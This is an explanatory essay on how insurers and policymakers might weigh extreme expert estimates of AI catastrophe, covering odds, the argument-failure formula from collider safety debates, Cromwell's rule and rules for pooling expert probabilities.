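# How to treat near-certain expert claims in estimates of AI catastrophe

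## Extreme claims about AI, and how an insurer reads a probability

Experts disagree, in some cases almost as much as possible, about the chance of an AI catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control caused by AI. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta and now head of AMI Labs, has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who works on AI safety, has put the chance of catastrophe at 99.99% (Axios, *Here's how AI could kill us all*). A legislator voting on a bill has to decide how to use both views before knowing which is right. Insurers have long faced the same difficulty, because they cover disasters with little or no record using probabilities from experts and their models.

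People in the AI field call a person's estimate of AI catastrophe "p(doom)", for "probability of doom". The term was jargon for years. Then on 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, backed him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026). Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

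*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that within three days dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action, with proposals ranging from a mandatory "kill switch" to a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Congressional leaders showed little urgency, and President Trump said he had no such concerns. The senior Democrat on one committee told Solender that people who bring "extreme predictions like that" usually undermine their own credibility. Hubinger's figure was a little over 10%, far from either end of the scale, but it sounded extreme because of what it measured. Axios compared it with a head of safety at Boeing telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

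### Belief and frequency

A frequency is a count, such as the number of crashes per million flights, while a subjective probability is a degree of belief. Someone who gives rain a 30% chance should consider 30 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. If that person is well calibrated, it will rain on about three in ten of the days they give a 30% chance.

Neither betting nor scoring forecasts works well for extinction, because a ticket that pays out when everyone is dead is worth nothing to its holder, and nobody will be around to check the score. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, recalls that the psychologist Philip Tetlock tested vague expert predictions by tying each one to something measurable, setting a deadline and waiting. Tetlock's newer project, which uses AI systems as forecasters, also covers smaller AI disasters, down to the loss of a thousand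 lives or a billion pounds, because people can observe those and may learn something from them about the larger ones. The project's forecasts of the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people are below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050.

Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, is harsher and calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Shendruk argues that rain forecasts rest on physics and centuries of records, and the odds of dying in a plane crash on a hundred years of safety data, but that p(doom) has no comparable basis. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who helped to found the field of neural networks, partly agrees. In an interview that Harford quotes, he called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

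Shendruk is right that nobody has measured p(doom), but an estimate can still be useful because any decision about the danger assumes some probability. A government that spends nothing on it, for example, is acting as if the probability were very low. P(doom) also differs less from ordinary risk estimates than it seems to. The philosopher Bradley (2024) points out in *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain* that the standard database of hurricanes that struck the Atlantic coast of the United States holds about 300 storms, only a third of them major. Once they are split by region, there are too few for a reliable statistical model. An insurer's probability for the worst hurricane in a particular state is therefore also partly judgement, though it has far more physics and history behind it than any p(doom).

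Bradley describes that difference using the economist John Maynard Keynes's distinction between the balance of the evidence, which determines the probability, and its weight, which determines how much confidence the probability deserves. Someone might estimate tomorrow's chance of rain from the usual share of rainy days, then consult the best weather models and get the same figure. The figure now deserves much more confidence. When the evidence has little weight, people face ambiguity, which is uncertainty about what the probability is. Axios observes that a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for this uncertainty inside an AI lab.

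### Odds

Two near-certain claims can look close as percentages but be far apart in odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, or p/(1 − p). A probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, 99% is 99 to 1, and 99.99% is 9,999 to 1. Going from 99% to 99.99% adds less than one percentage point but multiplies the odds by 101. It also cuts the chance that the event does not happen from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand. The same step up from 50% multiplies the odds by 1.04.

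Odds also show how much evidence a claim requires. Under Bayes' rule, a person's new odds are the old odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the event will happen than if it won't. Someone who starts at even odds needs evidence of strength 99 to reach 99%, and of strength 9,999 to reach 99.99%. Suppose researchers then make a discovery that is a hundred times more probable if people can control AI than if they can't. Someone at 99% should drop to about 50%, but someone at 99.99% should drop only to about 99%.

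Yampolskiy's own figure has grown in this way. In *Roman Yampolskiy*, a podcast interview on Digital Disruption, the host asked whether 99.99% was missing a couple of nines. "Keep adding nines," he answered, explaining that he has to add another each time he meets someone who fears AI for reasons independent of his own. Each extra nine multiplies the odds by about ten, so, taken literally, one such meeting is evidence with a likelihood ratio of ten, which is strong evidence to get from a conversation. LeCun gave a figure below 0.01% in 2024, or odds longer than 1 to 9,999, so the two men's odds differ by a factor of roughly a hundred million or more.

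### From a probability to a price

An insurer starts from the expected loss, which is the sum of probability times loss over all possible events. In a simple example from Bradley, each of 100 sites has a 5% chance of a large hurricane next year. If each strike costs the insurer 1 million, the expected loss on each policy is 50,000. If the insurer charges 100,000 per policy, it collects 10 million and expects to pay 5 million in claims and keep the other 5 million.

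The 50,000 above the expected loss is the loading, which an insurer adds for volatility, for capital and for doubt about the estimate. The insurer needs it because the expected loss doesn't show how much claims vary from year to year. If hurricanes strike the sites independently, claims will exceed premiums only when more than ten sites are hit, which has a chance of about 1%. If one storm hits either all the sites or none, expected claims are still 5 million, but in one year out of twenty the insurer owes 100 million and has collected only 10 million. Real disasters fall somewhere between these two cases.

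Reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, often use a formula by Rodney Kreps in which the price is the expected loss plus a loading. The loading is a multiple of the standard deviation, which measures how widely the loss varies from year to year. For one site the standard deviation is about 218,000, so a loading of 50,000 means a multiple of 0.23. The multiple goes up when the new contract tends to lose money in the same years as the insurer's other contracts, when capital is expensive, or when the insurer is more cautious.

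To decide how much capital to hold, an insurer uses the exceedance probability of a sum, which is the chance that the year's claims come to more than that sum. The insurer or its regulator chooses an acceptable chance of ruin, say 0.2% a year, and the insurer holds the smallest sum whose exceedance probability is no higher. The expected loss is the same for the independent hurricanes and the single storm, but the insurer needs only 12 million for the hurricanes and the full 100 million for the single storm, because the chance of owing that much is 5%.

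What does an error in the probability do to these sums? Take a single policy that pays 100 million.

| Stated yearly probability | Odds | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 to 9,999 | 10,000 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 1 million |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 50 million |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 99 million |
| 99.99% | 9,999 to 1 | 99.99 million |

The difference between 99% and 99.99% hardly matters to an insurer, because the premium would be about as large as the payout either way and nobody would buy the policy. At the low end, confusing 0.01% with 1% makes the expected loss wrong by a factor of a hundred. Small errors can matter even more for capital. With a tolerance of 0.2%, the capital rule requires nothing for a policy on a 0.01% event, but the whole 100 million if the true chance is 0.5%.

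The mathematician Gowers, who is undecided about how large the danger is, does the same calculation with lives in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). If mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1% (he means 0.1 percentage points), the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. The argument depends on the starting probability, though it appears to work at any level. If LeCun's 0.01% is right, removing the danger altogether saves an expected 800,000 lives or so, a tenth of Gowers's figure. If Yampolskiy's 99.99% is right, a cut of 0.1 points means reducing the odds of extinction elevenfold, from 9,999:1 to about 908:1.

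Most insurance contracts run for a year, while p(doom) figures cover a decade or a century. At a constant yearly risk, 10% in a decade is about 1% a year. Shendruk takes Hubinger's "within the next decade" to mean by 2030, which would make the rate about 2.6% a year. The 99.99% that Yampolskiy discussed on Digital Disruption covered the next hundred years and comes to 8.8% a year. A constant rate is a crude assumption for a danger that depends on technology nobody has built yet, but under it the yearly rates for 10% in a decade and 99.99% in a century differ only by a factor of about eight.

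### Catastrophe models

Insurers usually estimate the yearly probability of a disaster with a catastrophe model rather than taking it from one expert. The model simulates thousands of possible disasters and gives each a yearly rate and an insured loss. For hurricanes, the modellers generate storms with different tracks and strengths, work out the wind and water at each insured building, estimate the damage and add up what insurers would pay. They then rank the storms by insured loss and add up their yearly rates, starting with the largest loss. If the rates of all storms with losses above 50 million sum to 0.01, the chance of a loss above 50 million is about 1% a year.

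That ranking is least reliable at the top. Most of the money at risk is in rare, very damaging events, and Bradley notes that insurers know least about these. Modellers often simulate "statistical storms" to fill gaps in the record, and climate change is pushing the conditions that produce hurricanes outside their historical range. Rival models remain in use because there are too few large storms to show which is best. In one of Bradley's illustrations, an insurer with a ruin tolerance of 0.2% would need about 10 million in capital to guard against all three candidate loss curves, and 8 million if it trusted only one. An insurer that misjudges ordinary storms finds out from its claims within a few years and can change its prices, but it discovers a mistake about the one-in-500-year storm only when that storm arrives.

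### Number, tone and condition

An insurer who wanted to use public statements about AI would first have to work out what kind of statement each one is. Listeners tend to confuse an extreme number, a confident tone and a claim that holds only if something else happens first.

LeCun's "zero concerns" describes a state of mind, and a person can be unworried about a risk without believing that its probability is zero. He has also said that any guess is a wild one and that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", as Axios reports. That comparison sets an upper limit on the probability of doom, but nobody has measured the probability of a nuclear holocaust either. Hinton does give a number, 10% to 20%, but warns that such figures are gut feelings. Hubinger's post used emphatic language ("we really do earnestly believe") for a claim about what could happen, and his number left a nearly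 90% chance of human survival.

Forecasters may also choose their tone for effect. Harford notes that people often make forecasts to gain attention or reputation. Some observers saw Hubinger's post, published weeks before a stock-market listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, as deliberate fear marketing. An insurer would want to know about such a motive, though it would not show whether the estimate is good.

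The condition in an extreme claim is the easiest part to overlook. Axios quotes Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, as writing that if people build superintelligence and alignment is no more robust than it is now, he expects them to "permanently lose control of it". He gives no probability for either condition, but the loss of control sounds like a prediction of catastrophe when quoted alone.

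Yampolskiy's 99% needs the same care. When the host of the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) asked in September whether the figure had changed, he replied that it stands for the impossibility of building a controlled superintelligence. He compared it with the odds of building a perpetual motion machine and called it "a general statement", in which the separate nines measure nothing. On that account, 99% is the chance of catastrophe *if* someone builds superintelligence. The overall chance also depends on whether anyone does. If there were a 60% chance that someone would, and no other route to disaster, the overall chance of catastrophe would be about 60%.

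On Digital Disruption, however, Yampolskiy accepted 99.99% as his figure for the next hundred years with no such condition. He stopped short of 100% because people might choose to build only narrow AI tools, and because he could be wrong: "Maybe one of my proofs arguments is not solid". An insurer who used 99.99% to set a price would be relying on a precision that he himself disclaims. To use his claim, the insurer would need to estimate the chance that someone builds superintelligence and the chance that his argument is sound.

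## Why a stated zero or one depends on the argument behind it

An expert who calls a catastrophe impossible or certain has usually reached that view through an argument, and the argument may contain a mistake. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) works out how much this matters when the stated probability is extreme. It uses the example of CERN's Large Hadron Collider, which was then starting up. Critics feared that the collider could create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, and physicists had replied with a long paper that found no significant risk.

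### The argument-failure formula

Suppose scientists publish a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. They have calculated the chance of the catastrophe if their argument is sound. They can allow for doubt about parts of the argument, but not for the chance that the whole has a flaw they missed, since that would take a further argument, which could have a flaw of its own. The reader has to make that allowance. With X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound", the rules of probability give:

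P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

P(X | A) is the figure in the report, the probability of the catastrophe (X) if the argument is sound (A). P(not A) is the probability of argument failure, meaning that the reasoning is unsound, whether or not its conclusion is true. P(X | not A) is the fallback probability, the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is unsound.

Ord and colleagues imagine that the argument looks very solid, so the reader gives it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. The reader also thinks the catastrophe would be very unlikely even if the argument were flawed, and puts that chance at one in a thousand too. The possibility that the argument is sound then adds just under one in a billion to the total, and the possibility that it is flawed adds one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's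 figure of one in a billion. If the catastrophe did happen, a flaw in the report would be about a thousand times more likely to explain it than a one-in-a-billion accident.

If the scientists had called the catastrophe impossible instead of giving it a one-in-a-billion chance, P(X | A) would be zero, but this reader's estimate would still be one in a million.

The formula also pulls down claims near 1. The table assumes a 1% chance of argument failure and a fallback probability of 10%.

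| Stated probability | Stated odds | Revised probability | Revised odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1% | 1 to 999 |
| 0.01% | 1 to 9,999 | 0.11% | 1 to 909 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 1.09% | 1 to 91 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 49.6% | about 1 to 1 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 98.1% | 52 to 1 |
| 99.99% | 9,999 to 1 | 99.09% | 109 to 1 |
| 100% | infinite | 99.1% | 110 to 1 |

Stated figures in the middle of the scale barely change, while 99.99% and 100% end up nearly equal. The adjustment is larger at the top than at the bottom only because the fallback in this example is low. With a fallback of 50%, stated figures of 0 and 100% would each move half a point toward 50%.

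Ord and colleagues accept that hidden flaws should make ordinary reported probabilities too high as often as too low, so that the errors cancel out. But practically any other value would be higher than one in a billion, so hidden flaws are more likely to make a figure that small too low than too high.

### Theory, model and calculation

How probable is a flaw? Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculation. For an asteroid that might hit the Earth, the theory is Newton's or Einstein's account of gravity. The model describes the particular case, including where the asteroid is, how fast it is moving and which other bodies the modeller can safely ignore. The calculation turns the model into a probability. An argument is sound only if all of these hold up:

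P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

T means that the theory is adequate, M that the model is adequate, and C that the calculation is correct. A theory can be adequate without being true. Newton's mechanics, for example, is adequate for asteroids but not for the electrons in an atom.

Ord and colleagues have error rates only for calculation, and these come from other fields. Hospital studies suggest that staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though a patient's life may depend on the calculation. Roughly 11% of statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, and audits of spreadsheets in everyday use found errors in about 88% of them. Ord and colleagues suggest one mistake per thousand simple calculations as a reasonable guess for risk analysts. Most mistakes do little harm, and much of the 11% comes from rounding and copying.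 But some are disastrous. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

For models and theories, they offer historical cases instead of rates. In March 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's temperature and the rate at which heat flows through rock that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory was at fault, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the Earth from within. These cases show that excellent scientists can be badly wrong, but we can't calculate a failure rate from them because nobody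 has counted the models and theories that worked.

Retraction rates provide a rough check on how often whole arguments fail. Journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers in MEDLINE, a large database of biomedical research. One statistical estimate put the rate at between 1 and 10 in 1,000 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Ord and colleagues treat this estimate as a minimum because many flawed papers are never retracted, though they concede that physics may do better than biomedicine. But a paper's conclusion can hold even if one of its steps is wrong. One in a thousand seems a fair order of magnitude for the chance that a careful scientific paper's argument fails. An informal argument in an interview presumably fails much more often.

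### The collider safety reports

Ord and colleagues applied the formula to real arguments, starting with one about an older machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory near New York. Some people feared that it would produce a clump of hypothetical "strange matter" that could convert the whole planet into more of it. The usual reply is that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all over the universe, many at much higher energies, and the Moon has survived them. An influential 1999 paper used this reasoning to put the risk at no more than two in a billion per year of operation. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of a mistake somewhere in the argument would be 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk.

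The safety argument did contain a flaw. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. When they corrected for this, they got a bound of one in a trillion per year, which was lower than the old one, so the conclusion held even though the original argument for it had failed. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2004), the physicist Adrian Kent had already identified misstated probabilities in the safety papers. He argued that scientists without expertise in risk analysis or public policy cannot be relied on to interpret the risks correctly.

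The arguments about black holes changed more often. Johnson (2017) traces them from a lawyer's point of view in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*. In 1999 physicists gave an assurance that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams of theorists showed that under certain assumptions the Large Hadron Collider could make one. In 2003 a CERN group replied that any such black hole would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, a process that nobody has observed. In 2004 a pioneer of the theory questioned it, and CERN commissioned new work.

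Ord and colleagues praise a 2008 paper by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano for combining several arguments. Giddings and Mangano argue that tiny black holes would decay almost immediately according to several different physical theories. If those theories are wrong, the black holes would probably keep their electric charge. Charged black holes created by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth instead of flying through it, and the Earth has come to no harm. If the black holes are both stable and neutral, some would grow too slowly to destroy the Earth before its natural end. Any that grew fast enough to matter would long ago have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. If three such arguments each had a 1% chance of failing, independently of one another, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million.

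Ord and colleagues still thought this was not enough. Destroying the Earth would have killed at least 6.5 billion people, the population at the time. If society would tolerate an expected 1,000 deaths from the experiment, the chance that the safety argument is flawed, multiplied by the probability of disaster if it is, must stay below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the chance of a flaw were only 1 in 10,000, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be under 0.15%, and they saw no basis for a figure that low without a further argument. The collider has since run for years, but we would expect the same record whether the risk was one in ten million or zero.

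Johnson also worries about who wrote the reports, because all five members of CERN's safety group came from its own theory division. John Ellis, a CERN physicist who worked on one of the reports, told *Physics World* that the reviews had no scientific motivation and were "a foregone conclusion", because the cosmic ray argument always settled the matter. Ellis may well have been right, but people who are sure of the answer in advance are less likely to notice a flaw in the reasoning behind it.

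### Cromwell's rule

Another reason to avoid a flat zero is that evidence can never raise it. Bayes' rule multiplies the old odds by the strength of the evidence, so odds of zero stay at zero. A probability of 1 means infinite odds, which no finite piece of evidence can bring down. The statistician Dennis Lindley gave the name Cromwell's rule to the principle that nobody should assign a probability of exactly 0 or 1 to anything except a truth of logic, such as 2 + 2 = 4. The name refers to Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 asked the General Assembly of the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken".

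A stranger has two ordinary coins and one with heads on both sides, and tosses one of them repeatedly. An onlooker who thinks the stranger picked at random starts by giving the trick coin a one-in-three chance. This rises to 80% after three heads in a row and 99.8% after ten. A second onlooker, certain that the coin is fair, would stay at zero even after a thousand heads. Someone who had given the trick coin even one chance in a million would be at about 50% after twenty.

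Cromwell's rule applies only to the exact endpoints, so it gives no guidance on whether one in a billion is too low.

### Inside and outside an argument

Few people who say "zero" mean exactly zero. Often they are reporting their confidence inside an argument, which is the probability that follows if every premise and step is right. Their confidence outside the argument also allows for the chance that the argument is wrong. Suppose an election model gives a candidate a 99.9999999% chance of winning. Someone who sees a 1% chance of a serious error in the model, and would call the race even if there were one, should put the candidate's chance of winning at about 99.5%.

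Listeners often can't tell whether a stated probability already allows for a flaw in the argument behind it. Anyone applying the argument-failure formula needs to know, because the formula counts the same doubt twice if the speaker has already allowed for it. Yampolskiy, for one, gave a possible flaw in his proofs as a reason for stopping short of 100%. *In defence of epistemic modesty*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar distinction between "credence by my lights" and "credence all things considered", which takes account of what equally well-informed people think. It recommends reporting "credence by my lights" because that makes opinions easier to combine.

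### The fallback probability is a guess

In the one-in-a-billion example, the revised figure depends almost entirely on the fallback. With a flaw chance of one in a thousand, a fallback of 1 gives a revised probability of one in a thousand, and a fallback of 1% gives one in 100,000. If the reader would still put the catastrophe at one in a billion without the argument, the figure doesn't change. Ord and colleagues admit that the fallback is the hardest term to estimate and that "we really have very little idea" what it should be for the collider.

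Engineers who certify safety software sometimes avoid guessing the fallback value by assuming the worst. *Confidence* (Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright, 2007) considers an expert who says only that a system's failure rate is below y with probability 1 − x. In the worst case that fits this statement, the system fails at rate y if the expert is right and every time if the expert is wrong. The chance of failure on a given occasion is then at most x + y − xy, which is the argument-failure formula with a fallback of 1. An expert who is 99% sure that a shutdown system fails less than once in a thousand demands can therefore guarantee only that the chance of failure on a given demand is at most about 1.1%, eleven times the claimed rate.

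Assessors already do something like this informally. For the protection system at Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England, they changed the judged failure rate by a factor of ten because of doubts about the software's development. In an experiment by Bloomfield and colleagues, three of 12 experts gave the system under review a very high failure rate. The other nine were about 90% confident that it would fail on fewer than one demand in a hundred, but allowing for their remaining doubt raised the expected rate to about one in a hundred.

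A fallback of 1 is sensible for a shutdown system, which might well fail every time if its software is bad, but it is far too high for the collider. Even if Giddings and Mangano's paper contained a mistake, a black hole would still have to form, last, stay neutral and grow quickly before anyone was in danger. A physicist could reasonably argue from this that the fallback is below 0.15%, and the case against the safety report is weakest on this point.

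In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, on the blog Reflective Altruism, the philosopher David Thorstad (2025) objects to giving a strong claim a 1% chance simply because one cannot rule it out. Countless such claims compete with one another and cannot all be true, so most must have tiny probabilities. For example, he would readily give less than one chance in 10^100 to the claim that everyone in the future will be tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols. Thorstad was writing about predictions for the distant future, but the objection applies to how low any fallback can reasonably be set. Richard Yetter-Chappell, one of the philosophers he was criticising, replied that reasonable people disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with, and that neither side can treat its own starting point as the default.

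Ord and colleagues consider the objection that their method would forbid everything, since nobody can strictly prove that dropping a pencil is safe. They reply that no plausible mechanism connects a dropped pencil with the end of the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause the disaster, and the two risks cancel. The fallback estimate, which applies if the expert argument is wrong, should therefore be well above zero only if there is a plausible mechanism for catastrophe. Ćirković (2012), in *Small Theories and Large Risks*, studies such mechanisms in theories that are improbable but predict catastrophe with high probability if true. A rival theory that has one chance in 10,000 of being right and gives a 90% chance of disaster adds 9 in 100,000 to the total. Listing such theories is laborious, and Ćirković finds no simple method for weighing them, but the list replaces a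 single guess with several that other people can check.

### How much a second argument helps

Ord and colleagues recommend independent arguments as the main way to reduce doubt. If two arguments for the same conclusion each have a 10% chance of failing, and the failures are unrelated, both fail only 1% of the time. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) tested this approach on a model of a software safety case. One argument rested on running the program many times without a failure, and the other on a mathematical proof that the program matched its specification. In a fairly plausible example, adding the proof cut the doubt to one third. This is useful but much less than the tenfold cut in the simple example, because a mistake in the specification could undermine both arguments.

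Littlewood and Wright also found cases in which a second argument that fully supported the claim lowered confidence in it. This can happen because a long run of perfect results can be a sign that the testing program cannot recognise a failure. They leave open how often this happens when experts judge real systems.

Repeated checks can all miss the same flaw if the checkers think alike. In 2007 one of the Large Hadron Collider's magnet units exploded during a test because its designers had overlooked a simple balance of forces, which four engineering reviews had also missed. Ord and colleagues suggest having a "red team" argue that the danger is real, against a "blue team" that tries to assess it objectively. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) similarly recommends outside challengers whose explicit goal is to find flaws in an AI developer's reasoning.

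### Near-certainties that should stand

Doubt about an argument changes a stated probability only if the probability given that the argument fails differs from the stated figure. The correction is P(not A) × (P(X | not A) − P(X | A)). Johnson therefore goes too far in concluding that a very small calculated risk is "virtually meaningless" because an error in the calculation is much more likely. For example, a lottery ticket may have one chance in 100 million of winning. The buyer may have a 1% chance of having misread the rules, a million times the chance of winning, but a misreading is no more likely to favour this ticket than any other, so the chance of winning is still about one in 100 million. Ord and colleagues themselves note that nobody could run a lottery if people could not predict probabilities below one in a million.

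They also suggest checking a model against the smaller, more common disasters it predicts. A hurricane model with a good record on ordinary storms deserves somewhat more trust on rare ones. A model that predicts only one unprecedented catastrophe has no such record.

In the blog post *Advancing Certainty*, komponisto gives the strongest defence of extreme confidence, arguing that doubt about a model is a claim that needs its own evidence. On this view, "science has been wrong before" is a poor reason to distrust a careful calculation, because scientists can find out why Kelvin went wrong and avoid repeating the mistake. If vague unease were reason enough, people could also never accept a very small probability, however good the evidence for it.

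Komponisto is right that a doubt should come with a reason, and a record of failures among similar arguments is one, even when nobody can point to the faulty step. Physicists in Kelvin's day had also studied their predecessors' errors, but they missed radioactivity because nobody knew to check for it.

Ord and colleagues accept that their argument-failure formula could also be wrong. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it is, and that readers should then accept the report's estimate of one in a billion. There is still a 10% chance that the right estimate is one in a million, so the weighted average is about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

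## What averaging rules do with zeros, ones and outliers

The argument-failure formula corrects one expert's probability. An insurer or a government usually has differing probabilities from several experts and needs a single one to set a premium or a budget. Statisticians call a formula for combining them a pooling rule.

Suppose ten experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 99%. The panel is invented, but LeCun and Yampolskiy are further apart than its two ends. Four rules are in common use:

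- **Arithmetic mean**, also called the linear pool: (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n. The ten figures add up to 192.11%, so the mean is 19.2%.
- **Median**: the middle answer, or the point halfway between the middle two if the number of experts is even. Here it is 5%.
- **Trimmed mean**: the arithmetic mean after dropping the same number of answers from each end. Without the 0.01% and the 99%, it is 11.6%.
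- **Geometric mean of odds**, also called the logarithmic pool: turn each probability into odds, multiply the odds together, take the nth root, and turn the result back into a probability. In symbols, o = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n) and p = o / (1 + o). The panel's pooled odds are about 1 to 19, or 5.0%.

The arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of odds are by far the most studied averaging rules, according to *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021). They often give similar results. In an example from *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024), three weather models put the chance that a hurricane hits Miami at 10%, 25% and 70%. The arithmetic mean is 35% and the geometric mean of odds is 31%. On the AI panel, the two rules differ almost fourfold. For a policy that pays 100 million, the expected loss is 19.2 million under the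 arithmetic mean and 5.0 million under the geometric mean of odds.

### One extreme answer

The 99% adds 9.9 points to the arithmetic mean, more than the other nine answers together. The 0.01% adds a thousandth of a point.

If the most worried expert says 99.9999% instead of 99%, the arithmetic mean rises by a tenth of a percentage point, but the geometric mean of odds rises from 5.0% to 11.6%. That expert's odds grow about ten-thousandfold, which multiplies the panel's odds by the tenth root of that, about 2.5. Each further nine multiplies the panel's odds by 1.26. Yampolskiy treats extra nines as a figure of speech, but under this rule an estimate with about fifteen nines from one expert would bring the panel to 50%.

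At the other end, if the least worried expert says exactly 0, the arithmetic mean doesn't visibly change. The geometric mean of odds falls to 0 whatever the other nine think, because any product that contains a zero is zero. Likewise, a single 100% pushes the pooled probability to 100%, but if the panel contains both a 0 and a 100%, the rule multiplies zero by infinity and the result is undefined. Some software returns 50% in that case, but Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) point out in *Every pooling rule has its world* that this is a convention added from outside the rule.

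| Rule | Original panel | 99% becomes 99.9999% | 0.01% becomes 0 | Both 0 and 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 19.2% | 19.3% | 19.2% | 19.3% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Trimmed mean | 11.6% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 11.6% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 5.0% | 11.6% | 0 | undefined |

The arithmetic mean has a milder version of the same problem. If nine experts had examined the danger closely and all said 0, the mean would still be 9.9% if one other person said 99%. The median resists both kinds of outlier, but it would also stay at 5% if the four most worried experts all moved to 100%, even if they had learned something important.

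### Shared and separate evidence

Neyman uses a coin of unknown bias to explain why no single rule is always right. Two experts have to forecast tomorrow's toss, and both start at 50%. Each then sees one trial toss come up heads and moves to two-thirds. If they saw the same toss, the right pooled forecast is also two-thirds. If they saw different tosses, it is three-quarters, because they have seen two heads between them. The experts give the same forecasts in both cases, so a rule that uses only those forecasts can't be right in both.

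Tammet and colleagues work out what each rule assumes about this overlap. The arithmetic mean is exact when the experts describe alternative cases, only one of which applies. For example, a claim about "Cambridge" might have a 30% chance of being true if the speaker means the English city and an 80% chance if the speaker means the one in Massachusetts. If both readings are equally likely, the claim has a 55% chance of being true. The geometric mean of odds is exact when the experts are all reporting the same evidence. It is also exact when two experts have separate evidence and each states log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) twice as large as that evidence supports.

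If the experts' evidence is fully independent and they all state it correctly, the right method is to multiply their odds without taking a root. Two experts who started at 50% and independently reached 80% should have a combined estimate of 94%. On the AI panel, this method gives an absurd chance of catastrophe of about one in six trillion. The experts haven't each collected independent evidence, and there is no reason to think they all started from 50%.

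People use the median and the trimmed mean because they suspect that a panel's highest and lowest estimates reflect more error than knowledge, not because a model of evidence leads to these methods. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, compared both with the plain mean of ten forecasts per question and found that all three did about equally well. Ten forecasts from one system probably differ much less than ten people's forecasts about AI, so the comparison is a weak guide to a panel whose estimates include 0.01% and 99%.

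No averaging rule works if the experts have different pieces of the evidence. Toby Ord gives an example in which three players are each dealt one card from a jack, a queen and a king, and the highest card wins. The first two players look at their own cards, and each privately tells a listener that the third has a 50% chance of winning. Any average of their estimates is 50%. But neither of them can have the king, or they would have said 0%, so the third player must have it and the right pooled answer is 100%.

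### Arithmetic or geometric?

Jaime Sevilla, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, recommends the geometric mean of odds as the default, mainly for its accuracy. In a 2014 comparison of pooling rules by the statistician Ville Satopää and colleagues, it was more accurate than the arithmetic mean and the median on 69 geopolitical questions answered by 1,300 forecasters. Sevilla also argues that the arithmetic mean loses the information in very low answers. If an outsider says 10% and an insider with private knowledge says one in 1,000, the arithmetic mean is about 5% and the geometric mean of odds is 1.0%. If the insider instead says one in 10,000, the arithmetic mean is still about 5%, but the geometric mean of odds falls to 0.3%.

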